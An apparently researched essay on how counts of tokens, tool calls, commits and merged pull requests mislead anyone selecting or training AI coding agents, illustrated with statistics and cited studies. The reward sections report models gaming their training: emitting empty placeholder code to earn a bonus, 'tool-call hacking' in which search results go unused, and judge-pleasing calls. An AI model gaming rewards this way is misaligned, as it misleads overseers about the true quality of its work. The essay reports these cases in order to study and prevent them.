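In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked, in a paper on monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it to control something. Keith Hoskin later reworded this into the better-known version, about a measure that becomes a target, and Marilyn Strathern made it popular, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025). The social scientist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law: the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more people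 will corrupt both the indicator and the activity behind it.

The law doesn't explain why the regularity collapses. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms.

- Regressional: the measure equals the goal plus some noise, so whoever picks a high score also picks favourable noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. The agent with the most merged pull requests this month is probably good, but it probably also had an easy set of tasks, and its total is likely to fall next month.
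- Extremal: the measure tracks the goal over the usual range and stops doing so at extreme values. The finding in *Agent trajectories as programs* that opening more files signals struggle beyond a certain point fits this pattern. So does an agent that opens more pull requests than its reviewers can read and only lengthens the queue.
- Causal: someone raises the measure by a route that doesn't affect the goal. A teacher who alters grades doesn't help anyone to learn. Careful agents may both run more tests and succeed more often, but an instruction to run every test ten times raises the number of tests without making an agent more careful.
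- Adversarial: someone with a different goal exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant retell the story, which may not be true, of a reward that the British authorities in India offered for dead cobras, and of the people who then bred cobras to collect it. A vendor that knows a customer renews contracts on the number of runs can split each job into three.

The first two kinds can arise from selection alone, but the causal kind requires someone to intervene. A buyer comparing finished products should therefore look first for lucky or extreme scores. A developer who trains an agent on a count has to worry about all four kinds, possibly including an agent that manipulates the count. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set such manipulation aside because its models were too weak for it, but considered it entirely plausible for later models.

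*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* questions whether the first mechanism, regressional Goodhart, belongs on the list. It argues that this mechanism may be only the unavoidable error from using an imperfect measure, whereas the law concerns unexpected failures. Manheim and Garrabrant call it the most fundamental of the four because it is unavoidable. For a buyer, the practical question is whether a count merely helps less than it seems to or leads to a worse choice than choosing at random. Selection can have either result, and a short calculation shows when each occurs.

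### Picking the busiest of 20 agents

Suppose a company has 20 agents and keeps the one with the highest count, M. Each agent's count is the sum of two parts:

M = V + B

For each agent, V is the value of its work and B is its busywork. Both are differences from the average agent, so a V of 0 means average value. Both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), with a standard deviation of 1 for V and 2 for B, so agents vary twice as much in busywork as in value.

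Assume first that V and B are independent. Their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) then add up to 1 + 4 = 5, so the standard deviation of M is √5, or about 2.24. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's count is therefore about 1.87 × √5 = 4.18 above average.

Since V contributes one fifth of the variance of M, on average one fifth of the winner's lead of 4.18, or about 0.84, is value. The other 3.34 is busywork. If the company could see V and pick by it, it would get 1.87 on average. Picking by the count is better than picking at random, which gives 0 on average, but it yields less than half of that 1.87.

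V and B may also be correlated. If their correlation is ρ and their standard deviations are σ_V and σ_B, the winner's expected value is:

1.87 × σ_V(σ_V + ρσ_B) / √(σ_V² + σ_B² + 2ρσ_Vσ_B)

The sign depends on σ_V + ρσ_B, which is negative when ρ is below −σ_V/σ_B, or −0.5 in this example. The agent with the highest count is then expected to be worse than average.

| Correlation between value and busywork | Expected value of the agent with the highest count |
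|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 0.84 |
| −0.3 | 0.38 |
| −0.5 | 0 |
| −0.6 | −0.23 |
| −0.9 | −1.26 |

A negative correlation between activity and success is quite possible. When the step limit is tight, every repeated search uses a step that could have gone to useful work. Stronger agents may also finish early, while weaker ones retry and start over.

A bad measure gives worse results when there are more agents to choose from. With 100 agents instead of 20, the highest count is about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The expected value of the agent with that count rises from 0.84 to 1.12 if V and B are independent, but falls from −0.23 to −0.31 if their correlation is −0.6.

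Majka and El-Mhamdi derive the same fraction in general form. If a is the variance of the goal, b is the variance of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and c is their covariance, the expected goal at a very high score is about (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) times the score. They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, so the fraction can't be negative, because that would require a correlation below −1 between the two. The reversal in the table can occur only because the agents differ more in busywork than in value.

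The result also depends on the normal distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends critically on the tails of the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, meaning how often that discrepancy is extreme. The paper calls Goodhart's law weak if pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal and strong if it is harmful. Long tails make trouble more likely. Activity counts may well have long tails, since an agent caught in a loop can make thousands of calls in an afternoon. If one of the 20 agents is looping, it will probably have the highest count, however useful the others are.

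Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, in which the goal keeps rising with the measure but the correlation between them fades among the top scorers. The independent case above is an example. They also construct an example of the strong form, in which the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is long-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is small. In that example, the expected goal falls towards its minimum as the measure rises.

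### Selection without gaming

The loss in this calculation comes entirely from the company's choice. None of the 20 agents has information about the count or changes its behaviour, and no vendor cheats.

*The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) makes the same argument about researchers. In its model, laboratories compete on publications and never cheat. Laboratories that publish more have their methods copied more often, and more of their students start laboratories of their own. Since careless methods produce publishable results faster, methods get worse and false findings become more common. The paper compares this with the giraffe's neck, which grew longer over generations because long-necked giraffes left more offspring, not because individual giraffes stretched.

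Smaldino and McElreath also looked at statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. Across 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences, covering 1960 to 2011, the average power to detect small effects was only 0.24 and showed no sign of improving, although statisticians had complained about it since 1962. They call their evidence persuasive but not conclusive, and researchers who deliberately cut corners to publish more could also have contributed.

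The process needs three conditions: methods must vary, the variation must affect which ones survive, and successful methods must pass to others. Agents can easily meet all three, because prompts differ, a company keeps those with the highest counts, and other teams copy them as a starting point for their own. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* states that if high output goes with less rigour, methods will worsen even if nobody acts strategically. A company that repeats the selection every quarter can therefore build up busywork that nobody asked for.

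### When choosing by the count works

If high output goes with more rigour, the same process improves the agents. In the table, a correlation of 0.5 between value and busywork gives a winner worth 1.41, about three quarters of the best possible result. A count with little busywork in it does better still. The winner would be worth 1.67 if B were independent of V and had a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 2. The case against activity counts is therefore empirical and can fail for a particular count and set of agents.

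A company can check this without measuring busywork, because for any mix of V and B in this model, the winner's expected value is 1.87 times the correlation between V and M. Someone only needs to grade a random sample of each agent's work and compare the grades with the counts. Some counts will probably correlate well with the grades. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that coding agents that put more effort into validation succeeded more often, so the number of test runs could be a fair guide among agents that nobody has tuned to run tests.

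Small comparisons can mislead. If value and count were uncorrelated, a sample of 20 agents would still show a correlation above 0.44 or below -0.44 about one time in 20. In the independent example, the true correlation is 0.45, and a test on 20 agents would detect it only about half the time. The company should also include agents with low and medium counts, because the correlation looks weaker among top scorers alone.

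A company's finding about what a metric rewards applies only while agents are under the same pressure to raise that metric. If a developer starts training agents on the number of test runs, the old correlation between test runs and work quality is weak evidence about the new agents, and someone has to grade their work again.

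## Judge counts of tokens, steps and tool calls

Researchers have compared agents' counts with graded results across thousands of runs, as a company can do on a small scale with samples of its own agents' work. They usually find first that failed runs are longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared three coding agents on two sets of software bugs. SWE-agent's failed runs were 12.6% longer than its successful ones on the first set and 18.5% longer on the second. OpenHands' failed runs were 31.0% and 82.5% longer.

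Long runs can fail more often than short ones even if the extra steps do no harm, because hard tasks make runs both longer and more likely to fail. A manager who sees this pattern might mistakenly conclude that a long run is a bad run.

### Longer runs on the same task

Mehtiyev and Assunção could test this explanation because the 19 agents in their study attempted almost exactly the same 500 bugs. They first compared each agent's failures with its own successes, and found that all 19 took more steps when they failed, from 14% to 112% more.

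They then compared different agents on the same bug. On the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others did not, the successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and the unsuccessful ones 39.6. Successful runs were longer on 263 of those bugs. The direction reversed because every agent took more steps on harder bugs and had most of its failures on them.

Both results can come from the same data. In an invented example, a company sorts 200 runs by difficulty and calls a run long if it took more than 30 steps.

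| Tasks | Short runs that succeeded | Long runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64 of 80 (80%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 68 of 100 (68%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Long runs fail more often overall but succeed more often on both easy and hard tasks, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. The overall rates in the bottom row are misleading because 80 of the 100 long runs were on hard tasks, compared with 20 of the short runs. If each group had been split evenly between easy and hard tasks, the same success rates on each would give 50% overall for short runs and 60% for long ones.

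To make this correction, a company needs to measure how difficult tasks are, and human estimates are a rough measure. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, compared the tokens that agents used on 500 bugs with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need to fix them. The two rankings agreed only modestly (a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 1 would mean the same order). On nearly 7% of the bugs that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, agents used more tokens than their average for bugs expected to take over an hour. The share of agents that solve a task, which Mehtiyev and Assunção used, better reflects how hard the task is for an agent, but a company can calculate it only if several agents have tried the same tasks.

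### The same agent on the same task

Comparing different agents on the same bug controls for difficulty, but the agents may differ in ability. Stronger agents may happen to take more steps, in which case giving a weak agent more steps might not help it. The relationship between token use and success also varies between agents. According to *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (2025), RepairAgent used more tokens when it failed, while OpenHands used more input tokens when it succeeded.

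Bai and colleagues controlled for agent ability by running the same agent four times on each bug and ranking the runs by cost. They did this with eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. Agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files much more often in the more expensive runs.

Of the four runs, the one that used the most tokens used about twice as many as the one that used the fewest on average, and up to 30 times as many in extreme cases. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times with the same prompt and code, and the trial with the most input tokens typically used about 2.5 times as many as the trial with the fewest. If one agent uses twice as many tokens as another on a handful of tasks, the difference may be due to chance.

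Even this comparison can't show what a larger budget would do. An agent that misreads a bug at its fifth step may take another 60 steps and then fail. The misreading caused both the length and the failure, so stopping the run earlier would not have made it succeed. To find out what extra work achieves, someone has to vary the amount of work while keeping the model and the tasks the same.

### Experiments that change the effort

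Many models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason. Researchers can run one model on the same tasks at each level and compare the scores.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compared different amounts of reasoning in Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and o4-mini. In 21 of 36 comparisons, more reasoning did not improve accuracy. Those models are now old, and recent results are more favourable to higher effort. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data work in large organisations, the GPT-6 and Claude models scored higher with each increase in effort. Going from high to extra-high effort added 1.9 to 11.5 points. Results for other models were mixed. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.3 at low effort, 26.9 at medium and 26.2 at high, though the drop from medium to high is within the margin of error.

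*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that high effort raised the scores of five models by 2.7 to 5.7 points and lowered that of a sixth, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by 3.7. Kimi did especially badly on 28 tasks that required it to notice a problem outside its own assignment, passing 52% of the test runs at the default setting and 27% at high effort. At high effort it wrote 26% more tokens per run but made 54 tool calls instead of 89, so a dashboard would show more activity by token count and less by tool calls. It concentrated on its assigned task and read less of the shared workspace, where the other problem was.

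A better average can also hide losses on individual tasks. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) finds that agents often solve more tasks at higher effort but fail some that they solved at lower effort. Some of these losses may be due to chance, since repeated runs vary, but a company that depends on a particular task should check the results for that task as well as the total.

Low effort does not always save tokens either. In *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), higher effort raised the share of five-task episodes that Gemini 3.1 Pro completed from 55% to 100%, and from 10% to 90% in a harder variant. Its token use barely changed. In another of the paper's comparisons, low effort used 13,274 tokens per solved task, more than medium effort (9,741) or high effort (11,652).

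When an agent already does a task perfectly, extra effort can only add cost. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) ran the model Opus 5 at five effort levels on two software projects. The scores were the same at every level, although on one project the highest level cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest. The model already had full marks at the default setting, so higher effort could not have raised the scores.

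### When more tokens go with better results

The best-known evidence in favour of high token use comes from Anthropic's 2025 account of its research system, in which a lead agent sends several sub-agents to search in parallel. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes its main figures. The system beat a single Claude Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. On one question, the single agent searched one by one for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 and failed, while the system divided the search among its sub-agents and found the answers. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

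The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent* reports that the number of tokens explained about 80% of the differences in performance in internal testing. "Explained" here means that scores and token counts varied together statistically. That doesn't prove that the tokens caused the better scores, but a cause is easy to see for this kind of question, because an agent that has to find hundreds of names will find more of them if it can search more.

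The same account contains evidence against maximising tokens. Performance improved more from upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 than from doubling the token budget of Claude Sonnet 3.7. Early versions of the system started 50 sub-agents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist.

Part of the advantage of using many agents may come from the extra computation. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams of agents the same number of tokens for reasoning. The questions required several facts in sequence, and the agents had to answer by reasoning alone. With 100 tokens, too few for useful reasoning, single agents averaged 29.0% and the best type of team 37.0%. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% and the best type of team 38.0%. At every budget above the smallest, the single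 agent was the best system or statistically tied with it.

Tran and Kiela explain this with a result from information theory. A message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the answer than the full text the first agent based it on, so a single agent that uses the full text perfectly loses nothing by working alone. Real models use long texts imperfectly, so teams may still help. The experiment doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because searching in parallel brings in new information that reasoning over the original text can't supply.

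Other changes raise success while lowering the count. *BrowseComp-Plus* tests search agents on a fixed collection of documents, so researchers can change only the search engine. With a better engine, GPT-5 made fewer searches and its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 70.1%.

*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compares the effects of using a better model and raising the effort setting in agents that look for the root causes of faults in computer systems. Replacing the model Luna with the stronger Sol led to fewer tool calls and raised the share of correct first answers by 14 to 18 percentage points. Raising the effort setting led to more tool calls and made runs take 1.5 to 4 times as long, but added only 2 to 4 points. Most of the additional queries did not change the agent's answer.

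These results are compatible because the comparisons vary different things. If only the effort changes and the task leaves room for improvement, more work often helps. If the model or the search engine changes, the better one may need less work to get a better result. If the tasks vary, the hard ones produce long runs and failures whatever the agent does. A dashboard total usually mixes all three kinds of variation.

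### Rewards for calling tools

None of the experiments so far rewarded an agent for being busy, but when developers reward tool calls in training, some models learn to make empty ones.

*DeepEyesV2* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to write and run code when answering questions about images. Without a special reward, the model stopped writing code and answered directly. With a bonus for producing code, it wrote working programs at first. Later in training it produced exactly one block of code per question, typically containing only placeholder comments that did nothing. A chart of code blocks per question would have shown the model using code every time.

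In other cases the calls are real, but there are far too many. Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy Is Enough*, trained a small model to answer chemistry questions that needed 3.15 tool calls on average. One version of the reward depended on recall, the share of the needed calls that the model made, and unneeded calls did not lower the reward. The model learned to make 18.33 calls per question, and half of them repeated a tool it had already used. It called 98% of the needed tools, but in 97% of runs it used up its limit of 16 turns without giving an answer.

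The remedy was to include precision, the share of the model's calls that were needed. A standard way to combine precision P and recall R is the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The model that called everything had a recall of 0.98, a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of about 0.33. When Dariani and colleagues trained on an F1 reward instead, the model made 3.06 calls per question and always finished. This reward requires a list of the correct calls for each question. Companies rarely have one for real work, where there may be many good ways to do a job.

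Other experiments had similar results. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), removing the reward's penalty for excess calls lowered the average score on three tests by about 9 points. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) tried rewarding a model only for choosing calls that suited its goal. The model made 5.36 calls per question, and its accuracy on search questions fell sharply to about 35%. With the full reward, which also required new information and discouraged repeated goals, the model made only 1.55 calls per question.

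But rewarding tool use can help, especially when a model would otherwise hardly try its tools. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026) explains that if a model's first attempts with a tool fail more often than its direct answers, training teaches it to avoid the tool before it has learned to use it well. In *AdaReasoner* (2026), a model scored 57.4% on a test of visual reasoning when trained without a tool reward, and 82.3% when trained with a tool reward weighted twice as heavily as accuracy.

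A moderate reward for tool calls may work best. *AdaVDR* (2026) trained an agent that researches questions about videos, and varied the reward for calls it didn't need. As the weight on these calls rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the average number of calls rose steadily from 9.10 to 11.75. Accuracy rose from 61% to 66% at a weight of 0.5, then fell to 62% at 0.6.

One way to avoid rewarding empty calls is to make the reward depend on the result. *OpenReward* (2025) trains an AI grader that can look things up before it judges, and rewards its tool use only when its final judgement is correct. The grader searched too much when its tool use was rewarded regardless of the judgement, and too little when only the judgement was rewarded.

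A correct answer after several searches doesn't prove that the searches helped. In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe research agents that make search calls but whose later reasoning largely doesn't depend on the results. They call this "tool-call hacking". To detect it, they replace a document that the agent has cited with an unrelated one and measure whether the agent becomes less confident that the material was helpful, as it should if it uses its sources.

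### Rewards for calling fewer tools

The opposite approach is to discourage tool calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) compared a reward for correct answers alone with one that also rewarded efficiency. In training, the second reward cut the average number of turns with a tool call from 6.83 to 2.77 for the smaller of two models. The paper reports no loss of accuracy in later tests, so many of the original calls were evidently unnecessary.

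Penalties for extra calls can also be too strong. OTC, a 2025 method, rewards an agent for correct answers that take few calls. Ye and colleagues say it compares each run with the agent's own shortest correct run on the same task. The standard therefore gets stricter as the agent's runs get shorter. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong efficiency penalties can make training unstable and reduce performance. It also objects to small fixed limits on calls, because they cut off hard tasks that need many steps.

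Ye and colleagues, whose conventionally trained model drifted towards making no calls at all, designed a reward to prevent this. Before training, they estimate how many calls each task needs and call this number its reference budget. The reward is then:

reward = V × [1 + 0.5 tanh(γ(1 − u))]

V is the value of the result, which is 1 for a success and a small partial credit for a failure that found some of the evidence. u is roughly the number of reference budgets that the run used, and γ sets how sharply the reward responds to u. Because tanh stays between −1 and 1, the bracket stays between 0.5 and 1.5. Each call uses one third of a budget in a task with a budget of 3, but only one tenth in a task with a budget of 10. Repeated calls count twice, and evidence that the agent never found adds to u. The partial credit is small enough that a failed run, however short, always earns less than a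 successful one.

They trained models of three sizes and tested each at low and high effort on GAIA, the question set where they had found the wasted calls. The number of calls fell in all six cases. Success rose in five and stayed the same in the sixth, where calls fell by 58.6%. On four other question sets, the middle-sized model made fewer calls but lost some accuracy, so the gains don't always carry over to new tasks.

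They also found that most removable calls brought back nothing new, and that this kind of waste had the weakest link with wrong answers. Exact or near repeats were less common but had a stronger link, as did clues that the agent found but never followed up. A total of tool calls doesn't show whether the agent ignored a clue.

### Whether graders favour longer work

If graders prefer long runs, a company that checks its counts against grades will find a correlation that is weak evidence of quality. There is little direct evidence on whether graders have this preference. The earlier example of a reward model that learns to score answers by their length was hypothetical, and it concerned the length of answers, not the number of steps taken to produce them.

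Some developers of training methods expect AI graders to reward the appearance of effort. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses an AI judge to help check whether a coding agent followed good working habits, such as repeatedly fixing and retesting its code. *Lean4AgenticRL* warns that an agent could rerun the same test command several times to mislead the judge. Its developers added a program that detects repeated and useless commands. The program can only subtract from the reward, so the agent has nothing to gain by exploiting it.

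*FaithEyes* (2026) varied the weight of a reward for tool use that depended on a judge's verdict. Accuracy fell when the weight exceeded 0.2, which the paper attributes to the model trading correctness for "judge-pleasing calls". However, the model made about one call per question at every weight, so pleasing the judge evidently didn't require longer work. The result shows a weakness in the judge but doesn't show that it prefers length.

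Dariani and colleagues used AI judges that saw only the question, the correct answer and the agent's answer, as did Tran and Kiela. The number of steps can't influence such a judge, although a long answer still might. A grader who reads the whole trace, or a manager who looks at the dashboard before reviewing the work, has more chance to be impressed by effort. A company can test its own graders, human or AI, by showing them the same result twice, once with a short trace and once with a trace padded with needless searches. If the padded version gets higher grades, the graders should judge the result without the trace.

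### What a high or low count means

A high count shows that an agent did a lot of work, and usually that the work was expensive. It doesn't show whether the task was hard, the agent was thorough or something went wrong. After a failure, it may mainly show how long the agent kept trying before it stopped. Bai and colleagues compared the 230 bugs that all eight models fixed with the 100 that none of them fixed. The models generally used more tokens on the unfixed bugs, but the increase was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2.

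A count can also be high because an agent kept working after it had succeeded. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) found that some coding agents kept polishing their solutions after all the tests had passed, even though they could see the tests and run them at any time.

A low count is just as ambiguous. The agent may have known what to do, given up early or skipped something important, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did when it read less of the shared workspace. Skipped checks are a warning sign but not proof of bad work. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, the agent Trae with a Doubao model spent only 0.1% of its steps on validation and still fixed 78% of the bugs.

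A low token count doesn't guarantee a low bill. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed 38.4% of the tokens from the output of an agent's tools. The bill rose 6.8% because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again.

The order of an agent's steps can be more informative than their number. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents do better when they read before they edit. The share of bugs fixed correlated fairly strongly with waiting longer before the first edit (0.68) and with spending more of the first ten steps on editing (−0.78). These correlations partly reflect differences between models, so forcing a weak agent to wait might not improve it. But a monitoring system can detect an early edit within ten steps, long before it can tell whether the run will be long. Mehtiyev and Assunção advise against using run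 length alone to detect failure.

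## Judge counts of commits, lines and pull requests

Counts of commits, lines and pull requests measure what a coding agent produced, so they are closer to measuring results than counts of tokens or tool calls are. Managers applied the same counts to human developers for decades, and researchers learned a lot about how these measures fail. Agents make one of the known problems much worse because they can open pull requests far faster than people can review them.

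### Lines and commits

In early 1982, managers at Apple were tracking how many lines of code their engineers wrote. *No Single Metric Captures Productivity* (Jaspan and Sadowski, 2019) retells how Bill Atkinson, the main designer of the user interface, optimised part of the graphics software. His count for that week was −2,000 lines, and the managers stopped asking him for the number.

Somebody has to read, test and maintain every line that stays in a product. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) cites an analysis that puts maintenance at around 70% of the total cost of software. A line count measures how much code was produced but leaves out the cost of keeping it.

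Larger changes from agents aren't better received, either. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) found that unmerged pull requests from five coding agents tended to be larger than merged ones. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents' fixes for slow software. Deletions made up 26% of the changed lines in the fixes that maintainers merged and 15% in those they rejected. A count of added lines leaves out these deletions.

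Counting commits also gives the most credit to the pull requests with the lowest odds of being merged. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), each additional commit in a pull request was associated with about 5% lower odds of a merge. The extra commits probably didn't cause the rejections, since reviewers who are unhappy with a change often ask for more commits.

Jaspan and Sadowski conclude that no metric adequately captures developer productivity and that looking for one is counterproductive. They recommend a set of metrics designed to answer a specific question. For example, a team that suspects slow tests are delaying its agents should measure how long the tests take.

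### SPACE and DORA's delivery measures

*The SPACE of Developer Productivity* (Forsgren, Storey and colleagues, 2021) sorts measures of developers' work into five dimensions: satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Commits, pull requests and completed code reviews come under activity. Activity may rise because better tools are helping developers, or because developers are working long hours to get around bad ones. The count doesn't show which, so the paper says that nobody should use activity data on its own to reward or penalise developers.

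Forsgren and colleagues recommend measures from at least three dimensions, including at least one survey. Adding pull requests to a dashboard that already shows commits doesn't add a dimension, because both measure activity. For a coding agent, a team could combine merged pull requests with defects found after release and a survey of how well reviewers are coping. An agent that overwhelms its reviewers would raise the count of merged pull requests and worsen the survey results. Forsgren and colleagues want measures that can conflict in this way, but SPACE doesn't specify how much of one is worth giving up for another. Ridgway raised this objection to multiple targets in 1956.

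DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google, measures how well whole teams deliver software. Forsgren and colleagues describe two of its measures, deployment frequency (how often an organisation successfully releases to production) and lead time for changes (how long a commit takes to reach production). DORA's other well-known measures cover stability, such as the share of releases that cause a failure and the time needed to recover from one. A team that looks only at the first two can improve its figures by releasing smaller changes with less testing.

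According to the review *Vibe Coding* (2026), DORA's 2024 developer survey linked AI adoption to worsening delivery throughput and stability, at a time when most people expected individual productivity gains. DORA's 2025 report linked AI adoption to higher throughput but still less stable delivery. Both findings are survey correlations, so the companies that adopted AI most may have differed in other ways. If the 2025 pattern is right, a chart of changes delivered would have improved while releases became less reliable.

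### The McKinsey dispute

In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey published an article that set off a public argument about all this. McKinsey's *Yes, you can measure software developer productivity* accepts DORA's measures and SPACE and adds four of its own:

- the time developers spend on coding, building and testing compared with integration and release work
- a survey that compares a company's technology and working practices with those of its peers
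- an analysis of what each individual contributes to the team's list of planned work
- a score for developers' skills.

Nearly 20 companies had used the approach, and McKinsey reports 20% to 30% fewer customer-reported product defects, along with happier customers and employees. McKinsey sells this kind of advice. It gives no comparison group, so other changes at those companies may explain some of the improvement. It also warns against simple counts, saying that developers may game a commit count by submitting smaller changes more often.

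The programmer Kent Beck and the former engineering manager Gergely Orosz replied to McKinsey within weeks. Their article, *Measuring developer productivity?*, divides software work into effort (such as planning and coding), output (the code or feature), outcome (what customers do differently) and impact (the value that comes back, such as revenue). They object that nearly all of McKinsey's additions measure effort or output. Measuring earlier in this sequence is easier but more likely to change behaviour in unwanted ways.

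Their main evidence is Beck's account of surveys at Facebook. The surveys gave useful feedback for about a year. Then the company combined the answers into a score, managers mentioned the score in performance reviews, and directors averaged it across their departments. Eventually managers were offering good reviews in exchange for good survey scores. This is one person's recollection of one company, but it matches the shift Austin had described in 1996, from using measurements for information to using them for motivation.

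Orosz and Beck take the demand for measurement seriously. They describe a meeting in which a sales manager reported $520,000 against a target of $600,000 and explained the shortfall, while the engineers could only list features. A chief executive who sees that contrast will reasonably want more from engineering. They also admit that late measures such as profit have a drawback, because it is nearly impossible to work out how much each person contributed. They suggest that each team should produce something every week that customers can see, which they themselves describe as an output.

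The two sides agree that counting lines or commits is a mistake. They disagree about whether a company can measure individuals' contributions without making the measurement unreliable. The Facebook case supports Beck and Orosz when pay or jobs depend on the result. With agents, the developers who tune them and the vendors who sell them face the same pressure.

### How many agent pull requests maintainers merge

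Most of what researchers know about agents' pull requests comes from AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan collected from public GitHub repositories for *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025). It held 456,535 pull requests by June 22, 2025, and OpenAI's Codex had opened 90% of them in less than two months. By August 1, 2025, it held 932,791 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). The version that Qi and colleagues used has 2.7 million.

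One developer in the dataset submitted 164 pull requests with an agent in three days, after submitting 176 without one in the previous three years. Li and colleagues found that the agent's changes altered the code's complexity less often than the developer's own. The two sets of pull requests didn't contain the same kind of work, so the enormous rise on a chart of pull requests wouldn't be a reliable measure of productivity, though some of the gain may be real.

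Merge rates vary a great deal with how researchers calculate them, though they look like a better measure because they leave out changes that maintainers turned down. The table's first column gives Li and colleagues' rates for projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). The second uses the same data but excludes pull requests that were still open. The third gives Ehsani and colleagues' rates for projects with over 100 stars.

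| Author | All requests, 500 stars or more | Closed requests only, 500 stars or more | All requests, over 100 stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 65.3% | 75.4% | 82.6% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 70.5% | 65.2% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 61.6% | 59.0% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 50.3% | 53.8% |
| Copilot | 38.2% | 54.3% | 43.0% |
| Humans | 76.8% | 82.7% | – |

Copilot is well behind Devin in the first column but ahead in the second, because about 30% of Copilot's pull requests were still open, compared with under 3% of Devin's. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) covered only projects with permissive licences, and only closed pull requests that someone other than the author had reviewed or commented on. Copilot was ahead there too, with 68.0% to Devin's 61.6%. Buyers shown the same dataset could choose either product, depending on whether the vendor's slide counted open pull requests as failures.

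The merge rate also depends on which projects a study covers. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* covers projects with over 100 stars, where maintainers merged 77% of agents' closed pull requests. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) used a threshold of 500 stars, and the figure was 61%. The mix of agents also affects the rate. Codex opened about two thirds of the pull requests in Ehsani and colleagues' study, and the overall merge rate falls from 71% to 51% when they are excluded.

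Merge rates also vary by task. Across the five agents, maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements. At those rates, an agent that had only fixed bugs and then switched half its work to documentation would raise its merge rate from 64% to 74% without getting better at either.

A merge also doesn't prove that somebody read the change carefully. In Li and colleagues' data, 58% of agents' pull requests and 75% of humans' had no explicit review. The median accepted Codex pull request closed 18 minutes after opening, compared with 3.9 hours for humans and 17.2 hours for Copilot. The short time for Codex may mean that the changes were plainly correct or that nobody looked closely, but the data don't show which.

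Merge counts can also hide human work. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, but only 54.9% of the merged ones went in without further modification, so about 46 of every 100 pull requests were merged as the agent first submitted them. Another 38 were modified before merging, and a merge count gives them the same credit even if a person made the changes.

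Qi and colleagues found that maintainers accepted 31% to 37% of performance fixes from agents with little or no record in the project and 70% from those with the best record. Tests and measurements in the pull request made no detectable difference to acceptance. Maintainers may be right to trust an agent that has done well before, but a new agent with equally good work would start with a lower merge rate.

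### What happens after the merge

Qi and colleagues also checked whether merged fixes did what their descriptions promised. They re-ran 30 merged performance fixes, and 18 delivered the promised improvement. Three fell short of the claim, and nine gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behaviour on inputs that no test covered. A chart of merged pull requests would count all 30 as successes. The researchers chose fixes that also changed a test, so the failure rate may differ for other fixes.

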